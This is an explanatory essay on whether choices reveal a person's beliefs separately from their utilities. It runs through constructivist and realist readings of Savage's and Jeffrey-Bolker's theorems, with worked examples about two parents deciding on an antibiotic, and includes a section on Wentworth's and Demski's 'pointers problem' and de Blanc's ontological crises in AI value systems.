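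If we define belief by its whole role in a person's mind, including its role in fear and inference, then her preferences are only one of several kinds of evidence about what she believes, and the interpretation that best fits all the evidence may not fit her preferences perfectly. Christensen seems to have the stronger argument here. But much of the view survives his objection, because he grants that preferences may be a quite reliable way of *measuring* degrees of belief, and Bradley's reading of Ramsey requires only that.

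### Defining belief and utility by a theorem

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that the theorems don't prove what constructivists conclude from them. A theorem like Savage's shows that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, but not that she actually does so. We can likewise represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, though it isn't one. Or suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, then acquires all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires while somehow keeping his own old preferences. The theorem would assign him the same belief and utility functions as before, and both would now be wrong.

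To close the gap, a constructivist must add a claim that connects the theorem's functions with people's actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this claim will be either unsupported or uninteresting. If it is an empirical claim about ordinary people, the evidence is against it. People make the choices in Allais's puzzle, and experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found preference reversals, which suggest that people habitually violate transitivity. Many shoppers will also drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer.

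A constructivist could say that expected utility only approximates people's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg answer that other theories at the same level of abstraction, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's cumulative prospect theory, approximate them better. The constructivist could also restrict the claim to agents who satisfy all the axioms, but Meacham and Weisberg say the claim would then be about creatures about whom nobody has any evidence.

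The alternative is to make the claim true by definition, so that "belief" and "utility" mean whatever functions the theorem supplies. Ordinary people break the axioms, so under this definition they have neither. Anyone who has both maximises expected utility automatically, so advising them to do it is pointless.

According to Thoma, constructivists usually reply to the complaint about pointless advice by taking the advice to be that one should have preferences that fit together well enough for such a representation to exist. This advice has content, because it rules out the uncle's prices and, in a single person, the directors' cycle. But it still misses a kind of failure we would ordinarily recognise. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of old whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. If his choices as a whole could be those of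 a puritan, a constructivist can only say that he never wanted the whisky.

The reply also requires the agent to have a complete ranking of a large domain of options. Wedgwood notes that on the constructivist reading, which he calls formalist, having a unique utility function is just having preferences that satisfy the axioms, and some of the axioms require such a ranking. He argues that a rational person need not have one. A constructivist would have to say that a person without this ranking has no single utility function, while a realist could still hold that her desires have measurable strengths.

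### Other beliefs that fit the same preferences

The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that the probability function in Savage's theorem is unique only if we have already chosen to combine beliefs and utilities by the usual formula. Another kind of belief, combined with utilities in another way, can yield exactly the same preferences. This is a problem for a constructivist who might call the function the agent's belief because it is unique.

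In his example, we replace each probability p by the number b = 9p + 1. Something certain gets 10 and something impossible gets 1. For Ann, a bacterial infection gets 7.3 and a viral one gets 3.7. The total is 11, although it is certain that the infection is one or the other and certainty is 10, so these numbers do not behave like probabilities on any scale. We then value an act by multiplying each outcome's utility by b, subtracting that utility once, and adding up the results:

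V(act) = Σ (b · u − u) = Σ 9p · u = 9 × EU(act)

Drug comes to 6.3 × 0.8 + 2.7 × 0.5 = 6.39 and Wait to 6.3 × 0.3 + 2.7 × 0.9 = 4.32. These are nine times Ann's old figures of 0.71 and 0.48. Every other act's figure is also multiplied by nine, so no preference or choice of hers could distinguish the two descriptions.

Zynda thought we could keep using probabilities for practical reasons, as long as we didn't take them too literally. Alan Hájek replied that the rival numbers are not probabilities, and that rational degrees of belief have to be. Elliott considers this irrelevant, because Ann's confidence is not itself a number and more than one set of numbers may describe it correctly, as is already true of utility. On his view, Zynda's numbers preserve the structure of Ann's opinions in a different notation.

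Some rivals pose more of a problem. Suppose Bea's degrees of belief are 0.6 for a bacterial infection and 0.2 for a viral one. These add up to only 0.8, but when she chooses, she gives the better outcome of each act 0.1 more weight than her degree of belief that it will happen. For Drug, she gives the better outcome a weight of 0.7 and the worse 0.3, and gets 0.71. For Wait, she gives the better outcome 0.3 and the worse 0.7, and gets 0.48. Bea will choose exactly as Ann does between any two such acts. Elliott would say she has a different psychology, less confident than Ann's and bolder. A constructivist has to say that "Ann" and "Bea" are two descriptions of one kind of agent, since the preferences are the same.

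She has to say the same of any other description that fits, including one that replaces part of a person's belief with state-dependent utility. This is awkward for anyone who wants to call Ann and Ben's conflict belief-driven. If only the parents' rankings of acts are real, those rankings still conflict. But the claim that they share a utility function and differ only in their beliefs would be true under the usual description and false under another that fits their choices equally well.

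## The view that utility concerns the agent's own model of the world

Ann and Ben assign utilities to outcomes such as a quick recovery with some side effects. Both think about illness in terms of infections, side effects and recoveries, so they can compare their utilities outcome by outcome. On another view of how values connect to the world, infections and recoveries are primarily parts of each parent's model of the world. A person's values then depend on quantities that she never observes and that may not exist, and she can act on those values only by estimating the quantities from what she sees. Defenders of this view agree that people act on expected utility, but unlike constructivists, they don't treat utility as a mere summary of preferences over acts.

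### Caring about what nobody observes

Wentworth (2020) sets out the view in *The Pointers Problem*, using a classical agent as a stand-in for a human. He was writing for researchers who want AI systems to pursue what people value, but his argument starts from textbook decision theory.

The agent has a causal model, which is a network of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. Ann's model might contain a variable for the kind of infection, with arrows to the child's temperature and the redness of his throat. She can look at the throat and read the thermometer, but she has to infer the infection. A variable that the agent never observes directly is called latent. Wentworth points out that most of what people think about is latent, including trees, cars and other people's feelings, since our eyes receive only light.

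He then argues that people's utility depends mostly on latent variables. Ann wants her child to be well, and a child who only looked well would not satisfy her. If X stands for all the variables in her model, her utility function is u(X), and she doesn't know the value of X. So she can't choose the act that gives the highest u(X). If o stands for what she has observed, the most she can do is choose the act a that maximises

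E[u(X) | o, do(a)]

This is her expected utility, given what she has seen and what she does. (The "do" marks the act as something she brings about, not as evidence about its causes.) Both the probabilities and the utilities refer to variables in her model.

An agent doesn't have to work out her utility u for the whole world, which would be impossible. If u is a sum of terms, one for each person she cares about, and her choice affects only the third person, she needs to compare only the third term under each option. So she can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about him.

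The parents in the antibiotic case will probably find out how well things went, but Wentworth points out that people often never do. One of his examples is paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. We would care whether our names were really on the plaque, but if someone left them off at the last minute, we might never know. An agent may therefore care about realised utility without ever being able to check it.

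### When the thing valued does not exist

A harder case for Wentworth is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, her utility function has an input that corresponds to nothing outside her model. Wentworth concludes that asking whether her values are actually satisfied is a "type error", a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing.

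On a simple reading, the example poses no difficulty. Suppose she lights incense every evening because she thinks ghosts probably exist and enjoy it. If her model also includes the possibility that there are no ghosts, and assigns values to evenings with and without incense in that case, she can update her belief and stop lighting the incense. Her preference then reverses, as Ann's did after the test. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, agrees that this is not a problem as long as her beliefs already cover how she would respond.

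He therefore changes the example. Suppose that she and almost everyone she knows try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and that this is how they justify honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives. When she learns that there are no ghosts, she may not know what to value any more. Demski describes three possible reactions:

- She keeps her values and gives up the explanation, so she still thinks that lying is wrong.
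- She gives up everything she had explained by ghosts. She still enjoys physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, but no longer cares much about truth, life or family.
- She goes through her values and keeps the ones she thinks she would have come to anyway, while rejecting those that the belief in ghosts had distorted.

She can't use Bayes' rule to choose between these reactions, because it gives her new probabilities for the states in her model but no values for outcomes she had never evaluated. Demski thinks she would need philosophical help and might reasonably distrust her own first reaction.

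A commenter replied that only a contrived mind would have most of its values depend on one such variable, and that most of a person's motives, such as protecting her family, would survive the news. That seems right about most people and ghosts, but Demski's other example, depression, is more ordinary. We talk about depression as if it were a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Someone who wanted to cure depression wouldn't stop caring on learning this, but she would have to decide what now counts as a cure. People adopt latent variables because they make a model simpler, quicker to use or more accurate, and a variable can do all of that without corresponding to a separate thing in the world.

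These cases interest Wentworth and Demski because they create a dilemma for anyone designing an AI system to help such a person. A system that relies on her model will share her mistakes, but a better model may not contain the inputs to her utility function. Demski reads Wentworth as proposing to translate between the two models, and doubts that a good translation always exists. He would prefer a system whose estimates track what she cares about, by her own standards. She might already trust an eminent psychiatrist this way if she thinks he can judge better than she can how depressed someone is.

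### Translating a utility function into a new model

Nine years before Wentworth, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described what happens when a single agent replaces its model. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing. In de Blanc's example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer calculate utility.

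De Blanc's answer is a translation, φ, that gives each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc chooses φ so that each model can stand in for the other. If we translate a state in the new model into the old one, predict there what an action would do, and translate the result back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent would see. He adds up the errors, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and a program searches for the translations that minimize the total.

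He tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program produced this translation:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
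| First (left end) | first | 0 |
| Second | second | 0 |
| Third | second or third, about half each | 0 |
| Fourth | third | 0 |
| Fifth (right end) | fourth (right end) | 1 |

So the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The goal was easy to translate because both corridors have a right end. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place instead, the same translation would give the new second place a utility of 1 and the new third place about 0.5. This 0.5 comes from the method of translation, and another method might have given a different value. It does not reflect uncertainty about the corridor, since the agent is now sure that it has five places, and the agent had no earlier view about a middle place. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states and the same actions and observations, and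 it would take too much computation for large ones.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post suggested a way to avoid such a crisis. The agent defines its utility on a rough outline of the world that it starts with and never gives up. Every more detailed hypothesis comes with a map back to the outline, so the agent always knows what a detailed state is worth. A woman who cares about people, for example, would start with a loose idea of what a person is, and could then learn about cells and atoms without revising her values. This approach keeps the ordinary utility function, but it works only if the outline is loose enough to fit whatever the agent learns later, so it seems to suit concepts like people and trees better than ghosts.

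### Jeffrey and Bolker's framework

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms and a proof, doesn't need a fixed set of outcomes. Savage kept states, outcomes and acts separate. Jeffrey treated all three as propositions, which are claims that may be true or false, such as "the infection is bacterial", "the child recovers quickly" and "we give the drug". The agent assigns each proposition a probability P and a value V, which Jeffrey called its desirability. The value is how good she expects things to be if the proposition is true.

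The main rule connects the value of a proposition to the values of its parts. If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose Ann hasn't decided yet and thinks she is as likely to give the drug as not. "Drug and bacterial" then has a probability of 0.35 and a value of 0.8, and "drug and viral" has a probability of 0.15 and a value of 0.5. If she gives the drug, one of these two must be true, so the value of giving it is

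(0.35 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.5) / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.71

This is the same as her expected utility in Savage's theory. It would still be 0.71 if she thought she was 90% likely to give the drug, because both probabilities would go up in the same proportion. Some philosophers object to her assigning any probability to her own act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites Isaac Levi, who argued that probabilities for one's own acts make no sense, and replies by James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who think deliberation often requires them.

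In Savage's theory, the 0.8 would be the utility of an outcome and would not depend on Ann's beliefs. In Jeffrey's theory it is another average. Suppose Ann thinks the drug has a 0.2 chance of causing a rash, and she values "drug and bacterial" at 0.85 without a rash and 0.6 with one. Her utility for "drug and bacterial" is then 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.8. We could then divide rashes into mild and severe ones. Bolker's axioms allow us to divide every proposition further, so we never reach a complete description at which beliefs stop mattering.

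Whether Ann and Ben share a utility function therefore depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If Ben agrees with Ann about the utilities 0.85 and 0.6 but thinks the chance of a rash is 0.4, he will value "drug and bacterial" at 0.75. The parents then disagree about the value of one of the four original outcomes, but only because their beliefs about rashes differ.

An agent's preferences also reveal less in this framework than in Savage's. Suppose a traveller's employer is about to send her to Cardiff, Bangkok or Amsterdam. We can describe her in two ways:

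| News she might receive | First description: probability, value | Second description: probability, value |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 0.25, 1 | 0.3, 1 |
| Cardiff or Bangkok | 0.75, 0.67 | 0.8, 0.75 |
| Bangkok | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6 |
| Cardiff or Amsterdam | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6 |
| Any of the three | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.6 |
| Bangkok or Amsterdam | 0.75, 0.33 | 0.7, 0.43 |
| Amsterdam | 0.25, 0 | 0.2, 0 |

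Both descriptions follow the averaging rule and put the seven pieces of news in the same order, including the three-way tie. Dividing the news more finely would not distinguish them, because the second description turns every value v into 3v/(v + 2), which never changes the order. But she thinks Cardiff and Amsterdam equally likely on the first description, and Cardiff more likely on the second. She also places Bangkok halfway up the scale on the first and three fifths of the way up on the second.

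So her preferences don't completely determine either her belief or her values. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in the encyclopedia's notes that any two different probability functions on Bolker's infinite set of propositions rank some propositions differently by how likely they are. Singling out one belief takes an extra assumption. A comment on the LessWrong post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions two that would work: that utility has no upper or lower limit, or that we can ask the agent directly which of two propositions she thinks more probable.

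### Demski's case for the framework

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) recommends Jeffrey and Bolker's framework over a view he calls reductive utility. On that view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, her utility function assigns a number to each configuration, and a computer could calculate that number as accurately as we like. Demski says he hasn't seen anyone defend the whole view in print, but he thinks many people assume a good part of it.

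One of his objections is that people don't think in terms of physical configurations. If Ann's utility function took particle positions as input, it would also need a procedure for identifying children and recoveries among the particles. In Jeffrey's framework, she can value propositions about her child directly. She may also believe in particles, but she infers both the particles and her child from experience, and neither has to be more basic than the other.

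His other main complaint is that the reductive view excludes some preferences that seem intelligible, because no program can calculate their utility functions. Suppose you get 10 units of utility if you ever press a certain button and lose 10 if you never do. You may press it on any day, and the days go on forever. A program that calculates your utility from the full history would look for a day on which you pressed the button. If you never pressed it, the program would search forever, because no finite number of days can show that you never press it.

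An agent in Jeffrey's framework only needs a probability that it will press. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never will, 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a press, the probability of ever pressing falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3. After two days, they are 1/5 and −6. The agent can easily calculate each step, and it can also see that pressing now is worth 10, so it presses.

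Demski would eventually go further and replace the utility function with a set of expectations, which the agent may revise in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit with a Dutch book. He takes this idea from logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical claims. He admits that if delay had some benefit, such an agent might never press the button, while always believing that it eventually would.

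Demski's post drew several objections. One reviewer agreed that utility shouldn't depend on microscopic physics, but thought Jeffrey and Bolker offered only a hint of a solution, because they don't specify what language the agent's propositions are in or how the agent should revise the propositions' values as it learns. The reviewer also thought the framework was unnecessary, since an agent can have a utility function over people or paperclips and learn physics separately.

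On computation, the reviewer doubted that anyone needs utility functions like the one for the button, which can leave an agent without a best plan. If each day of waiting brings a small bonus but never pressing is the worst outcome, pressing a day later is always better. The reviewer also doubted that expectations are always easier to calculate. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day n if the program finishes in exactly n steps. Although we can calculate the probability of a press on any given day, no program can calculate the probability that the button is ever pressed, so the agent can't calculate its expected utility.

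One reader objected that the framework misdescribes how people deliberate, because people consider how likely a result is separately from how good it would be. Another reader said he found no such separation in his own decisions. Demski replied that Savage's outcomes have to include everything the agent cares about, and that imagining outcomes in such detail is very demanding. He also conceded that he had not argued much against utility functions in general, only for a possibly more useful alternative to one view of them. His point about what people evaluate seems stronger than his point about computation. Ann can say what a quick recovery is worth to her without a complete description of the world, whether or not she could do the calculation for the button.

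### Whether two people's utilities are comparable

We can call a conflict belief-driven only if we can say that the people involved share a utility function over outcomes. That is hard if their models contain different variables.

Suppose Gail and Hugh both want their father's depression cured. Gail thinks of depression as a hidden condition, with the symptoms only as evidence of it. She gives its absence a utility of 1 and its presence 0. Hugh's model contains five symptoms and no hidden condition, and he gives the relief of each symptom a utility of 0.2. They agree that tablets would relieve four symptoms and therapy two, so Hugh gives tablets 0.8 and therapy 0.4, and prefers tablets. Gail suspects that tablets would only mask the condition. She puts the chance of removing it at 0.3 with tablets and 0.6 with therapy, so she prefers therapy.

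We could translate "the condition is gone" as "the symptoms won't come back when treatment stops". If Hugh cares about that too and expects the tablets to achieve it, the conflict comes from their beliefs. But Gail may also want the condition gone for its own sake, even if it would never cause another symptom. Nothing in Hugh's model corresponds to this, so in that case they have different values. If Gail has never separated the two ideas, there may be no exact answer to whether she and Hugh have the same utilities.

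Claims of shared utility can still be meaningful. In de Blanc's corridor, the right end had a clear counterpart in the new model, and most people's ideas of a child's recovery are probably close enough to have clear counterparts too. Ann and Ben can also compare their values in more and more detail, asking about rashes and then about severe rashes, until the answers no longer affect the choice. Gail and Hugh can't do this until they agree on what would count as a cure.

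## The view that belief and utility are separate facts, and whether choices can tell them apart

Ann and Ben agree about what would count as a cure, so they avoid Gail and Hugh's difficulty. But to say that they disagree only about the infection, we must also be able to separate what each believes from what each wants. The ordinary view is the realist one, that these are two separate facts about a person's mind, and there are good reasons for it. But the two facts are hard to work out from a person's choices, because many combinations of belief and desire would lead to the same choices.

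### Reasons to keep them apart

Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, say that subjective expected utility theory tacitly assumes two separate cognitive processes, one for judging how likely events are and another for judging how good their consequences would be.

Evidence affects belief and utility differently. The positive test lowered Ann's probability of a bacterial infection from 0.7 to 0.2, but it was not evidence about how bad a slow recovery would be. If she instead became less bothered by side effects, she would have no reason to change that probability.

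The same belief also guides decisions with very different stakes. Ann's 0.7 affects whether she gives the antibiotic, and it would affect which side of a one-dollar bet she took. To explain these choices by her tastes alone, we would need a separate taste for each.

Finally, only a belief can be mistaken about the infection. If the laboratory finds bacteria, Ben was wrong to be so confident of a virus, but no laboratory result could show that he was wrong to prefer a quick recovery. So other people can use someone's belief without sharing her values. The child's grandmother might ask Ann how likely a bacterial infection is, then combine the answer with her own dislike of side effects.

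These are good reasons to think that belief and utility have different roles in a person's mind, but they don't guarantee that we can work out either from her conduct. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a visitor to a remote country who needs to predict its election and consults a local expert. The expert expects a certain candidate to win, but she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she would no longer care about money, so she has no reason to bet on him. If the visitor relies on her bets, he will wrongly conclude that she expects the candidate to lose.

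### Exchanging a difference in belief for a difference in taste

An act that yields outcome x in state s gets a contribution of p(s)u(x) from that state. Only the product affects the agent's choices, so we can change the probability if we change the utility to compensate. Take any other belief q that gives a positive probability to every state that p does, and define a new utility function by

v(s, x) = (p(s)/q(s)) · u(x)

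Then q(s)v(s, x) = p(s)u(x) in every state, so all expected utilities stay the same, and so do all preferences. The new utility function is state-dependent because the multiplier p(s)/q(s) varies from state to state. q is an ordinary probability and combines with utility in the usual way, whereas Zynda's rival to Ann's belief was not a probability and needed an unusual formula.

Suppose we offer Ann and Ben two tickets, one that pays $1 if the infection is bacterial and one that pays $1 if it is viral. If we set the utility of winning nothing to 0, we can describe each parent in two ways.

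| | Probability of bacterial | Utility of $1 if bacterial | Utility of $1 if viral | Value of bacterial ticket | Value of viral ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, first description | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ann, second description | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ben, first description | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ben, second description | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On the first description, the parents value money alike but disagree about the infection. On the second, they agree that the two kinds of infection are equally likely but differ in taste: Ann would enjoy a dollar more if the infection were bacterial, and Ben would enjoy it more if it were viral. Both descriptions imply the same choices. The same multipliers apply to larger prizes, so raising the stakes won't show which description is right.

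We can do the same with the antibiotic by giving both parents a probability of 0.5 and multiplying Ann's utilities for the two bacterial outcomes by 1.4 and for the two viral ones by 0.6. Her expected utility is still 0.71 for Drug and 0.48 for Wait. On this description, Ann thinks that failing to treat a bacterial infection loses 0.7 in utility and treating a viral one loses 0.24, while for Ben the losses are 0.2 and 0.64. Their treatment thresholds are then about 0.26 and 0.76, on either side of the belief they share. Each of the four outcomes occurs in only one state, so the second description doesn't even look odd, and the parents just seem to disagree about which mistake is worse.

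### What Savage's theorem leaves open

Savage proved that preferences satisfying his axioms fit only one belief if each outcome has the same utility in every state. This does not exclude the second description, because his axioms do not require utility to be the same in every state. They require only that the agent ranks prizes in the same order in every state she takes seriously, and that the size of the prize does not affect which event she would rather bet on.

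The best-known illustration comes from Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Baccelli supposes that Mr Smith is a surgeon, and that his wife wants to know how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed. She has a decision theorist offer him bets of up to $100. If she lives, winning x dollars has a utility of x for him. Baccelli describes four ways in which her death might change that utility.

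| Mr Smith if she dies | Utility of x dollars if she dies | His probability of success | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | success is more likely if the prize is $100, but failure is if the prize is 25 cents |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | failure is less likely than something impossible |
| Devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | success is certain |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | the probability of success is 2/3 |

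Savage's axioms exclude the cautious husband, whose bets depend on the size of the prize, and the ascetic husband, who would rather have less money if his wife dies. The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy every axiom, but Savage's method gives the wrong belief for both. As Baccelli points out, if a person's preferences among bets depend on what the bets pay when an event happens, we can safely infer only that she gives the event some positive probability.

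Savage's response was to redescribe the outcomes. Mr Smith would win "$50 and the operation has failed" rather than just $50, and he could value that differently from "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Baccelli objects that Savage's theorem would then require Mr Smith to have preferences over impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Baccelli also objects that the redescription would rule out state-dependent utility from the start, although economists routinely assume it when they study insurance, where the value of money may depend on a person's health.

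Even if we require an outcome to be worth the same in every state, a person's choices may not settle what she believes. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in 1990 using two currencies. Suppose a trader knows that one euro will be worth either one dollar or two dollars tomorrow, and she is indifferent between winning $1 at the first rate and $1 at the second. If we assume a dollar has a constant value, she thinks the two rates equally likely. But she would also trade two tickets paying €1 at the first rate for one paying €1 at the second. If we assume instead that a euro has a constant value, she gives the second rate a probability of 2/3. Each assumption picks out exactly one belief, and both beliefs fit all her choices.

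### State-independence as a convention

One solution is to agree to always use the description with state-independent utility when there is one. According to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), some authors take the probabilities in that description to be the person's actual beliefs, while others deny that she has any actual belief beyond what describes her preferences.

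The convention is harmless for predicting choices between bets, since every description that fits gives the same predictions. It is also often plausible as a claim about someone's mind. Most people would enjoy a dollar equally whichever germ had caused a sore throat. The second description of Ann implies that a bacterial infection makes everything she might win 1.4 times as valuable to her, which would be a strange coincidence. It would be less strange for a husband to enjoy everything half as much after his wife's death.

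Grant and Karni show how the convention can go wrong when one person has to motivate another. A producer hires an advertising agent to promote a concert. Demand may be high, moderate or low, bringing in $200, $100 or $30. The agent can run a narrow campaign, or a wide one that takes more effort but rules out low demand. The producer can't see which one the agent runs. Both think the three levels of demand are equally likely under the narrow campaign. But the agent is envious, so compared with when demand is high, money is worth 1.5 times as much to him when demand is moderate and 2.5 times as much when it is low.

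Using the convention, the producer infers from the agent's bets that he gives high, moderate and low demand probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Since he seems so worried about low demand, she calculates that paying him $16 unless demand is low is enough to make him run the wide campaign. By his real belief and utilities, however, the narrow campaign is worth about 2.3 to him and the wide one 2, so he runs the narrow one. The producer's expected profit is about $99 instead of the $134 she had planned on. She could have expected $109 by paying him $1 whatever happened and accepting the narrow campaign.

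In a second version, envy adds a fixed amount to the agent's utility when demand is moderate or low but doesn't change the value of an extra dollar. The producer infers his belief correctly, but her contract still fails because she has misjudged how willing he is to avoid low demand. So correctly inferring someone's beliefs is not enough to predict what he will do when his actions can change the probabilities.

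### Acts that change the chances

Drèze had proposed using such acts to measure belief. When a person bets on an event he can't affect, we see only the product of its probability and the value of the prize. If he can make the event more or less likely, his choice also depends on how much he wants it to happen. In the concert example, $16 would be just enough for the wide campaign under the first description, so someone who saw the agent run the narrow one would know that this description was wrong.

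This method also has to deal with people who try to influence the result of a bet. Baccelli illustrates this problem with an archer, an example from Drèze. If we offer the archer $100 to miss a target, he may accept because he can miss on purpose, even if he is confident that he could hit it. A theory can account for this by including his power over the result. But Baccelli objects that we also want to know the beliefs of people without such power. Mr Smith can't affect his wife's operation, and Ann can't turn a viral infection into a bacterial one.

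### New evidence

Watching how Ann's choices change as she learns more does not by itself separate her belief from her utilities, though a realist might hope it would, since evidence should affect only her belief. On the second description, a positive test lowers her probability of a bacterial infection from 0.5 to about 0.1. Her utilities stay at 1.4 and 0.6, so the viral ticket is now worth four times as much to her as the bacterial one. On the first description, her probability falls to 0.2, and the viral ticket is again worth four times as much. In both cases she has updated by Bayes' rule and kept her tastes.

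The descriptions do differ about how often she expects a positive result. The test is positive in 9% of bacterial infections and 84% of viral ones, so she expects a positive result 31.5% of the time if she puts the probability of a bacterial infection at 0.7, but 46.5% if she puts it at 0.5. If we watch her decide in many similar cases, we can see how often each result leads her to change her choice. The economist Jay Lu proposed a method in 2019 that relies on such changes.

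To use these frequencies for Ann, we have to assume that her expectations about the test match what actually happens, which is a large assumption when the question is what she believes. It is also hard to apply to both parents. If Ben trusts the same figures for the test's accuracy, his probability of 0.2 leads him to expect a positive result 69% of the time, which differs from what Ann expects, so they can't both be right.

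### Bets on a proxy

In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) suggests adding a second uncertain event, called a proxy, that matters to the agent only through its connection with the first. The virus test could be a proxy for Ann if nobody will act on the result, because once we fix the kind of infection, she has no reason to care whether the test is positive.

Suppose we sell her a ticket that pays $1 if the test is positive, and we refund the price if the infection is bacterial. She can gain or lose money only if the infection is viral, so any special value money has for her in that state applies equally to the price and the prize, and cancels out. For small sums, she will consider 84 cents a fair price on either description. If we instead refund the price when the infection is viral, the fair price is 9 cents. From these two prices we can learn how she thinks the test is related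 to the infection, without assuming that money is worth the same to her in both states.

If we also know that she expects a positive result 31.5% of the time overall, we can find her probability p of a bacterial infection from

0.09p + 0.84(1 − p) = 0.315

which gives p = 0.7. If she expects a positive result 46.5% of the time, p is 0.5. We can't get this overall figure from an ordinary bet on the test, since she would pay 31.5 cents for a ticket on a positive result under either description. We need some other reason to think she accepts it, such as a published frequency that she trusts.

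Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in econometrics, where researchers study a relationship they can't measure directly by finding a third variable that meets certain conditions. One advantage is that we choose the proxy after we know which events interest us, so we can look for a proxy the agent has no reason to care about.

The method still assumes that the agent doesn't care about the proxy for its own sake. Bets alone can't confirm this, because a different belief about the test result, combined with a different preference between positive and negative, could again explain the same bets. If Ann secretly hopes for a positive result because she told Ben to order the test, we may misread her beliefs from the prices of her tickets. *Calibrating the Subjective* (Whitmeyer 2025) still treats belief as undetermined by choices when utility is state-dependent, except when there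 is a suitable proxy.

### Asking people what they believe

Mrs Smith could also ask her husband how likely the operation is to succeed. But people may lie, or not know how to put their confidence into a number. Economists usually prefer bets because they want to know the beliefs people are ready to act on, and because someone with money at stake has a reason to take the question seriously.

Paying people for accurate answers brings back the original problem. In a common method, people report a probability and lose part of their payment in proportion to the square of the error. If Ann believes 0.7 and values money equally in both states, she does best by reporting 0.7. But she also does best by reporting 0.7 if she believes 0.5 and her utility for money is 1.4 if the infection is bacterial and 0.6 otherwise. The payment can't show which description is right, so we have to rely on her honesty.

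We can also ask Mr Smith about his utilities. In a method developed by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, he compares imaginary prospects, such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed", or lotteries between them. The probabilities in these lotteries are stated, so his own beliefs don't affect his answers. Suppose his answers show that extra money would be worth half as much to him if his wife died. Since he bets as if success were twice as likely as failure, he must think them equally likely. If her death would leave him too devastated to care about money, his answers won't reveal how likely he thinks it is, but they will show that this is why his bets ignore failure, and not because he thinks failure is impossible.

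Nobody could offer Mr Smith a choice between these prospects, since he would have to choose whether his wife was alive. Baccelli accepts this and concludes that if a person can't influence an event, no complete method can recover their belief about it from choices alone. This seems right, since the proxy method uses bets but also needs assumptions that bets can't test. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, likewise accept that many probabilities fit the same preferences in Savage's framework, and look to economic theory for a reason to choose one.

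Belief and utility may still be separate facts even if choices can't tell them apart, just as two diseases with the same symptoms can have different causes. But a realist has to accept evidence besides choices, and a constructivist who rejects such evidence has no basis for saying that Ann and Ben differ in belief rather than taste.

### Disagreeing purely because of beliefs

Under the convention, Ann and Ben disagree only because their beliefs differ if we can describe both with the same state-independent utility function. Not every pair of people can be described this way, so when Ann and Ben can, we learn something about their preferences over bets, but not that they have the same tastes in any further sense. Whether they meet this test may also change if we choose a different currency as our standard.

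Under the methods that use influence, evidence or a proxy, the claim can be false even when the convention supports it. Ann and Ben might turn out to share a probability of 0.5 and differ only in their tastes. However, each method requires an assumption about the parents, such as that they expect test results at the rate they actually occur, or that they don't care about the test for its own sake.

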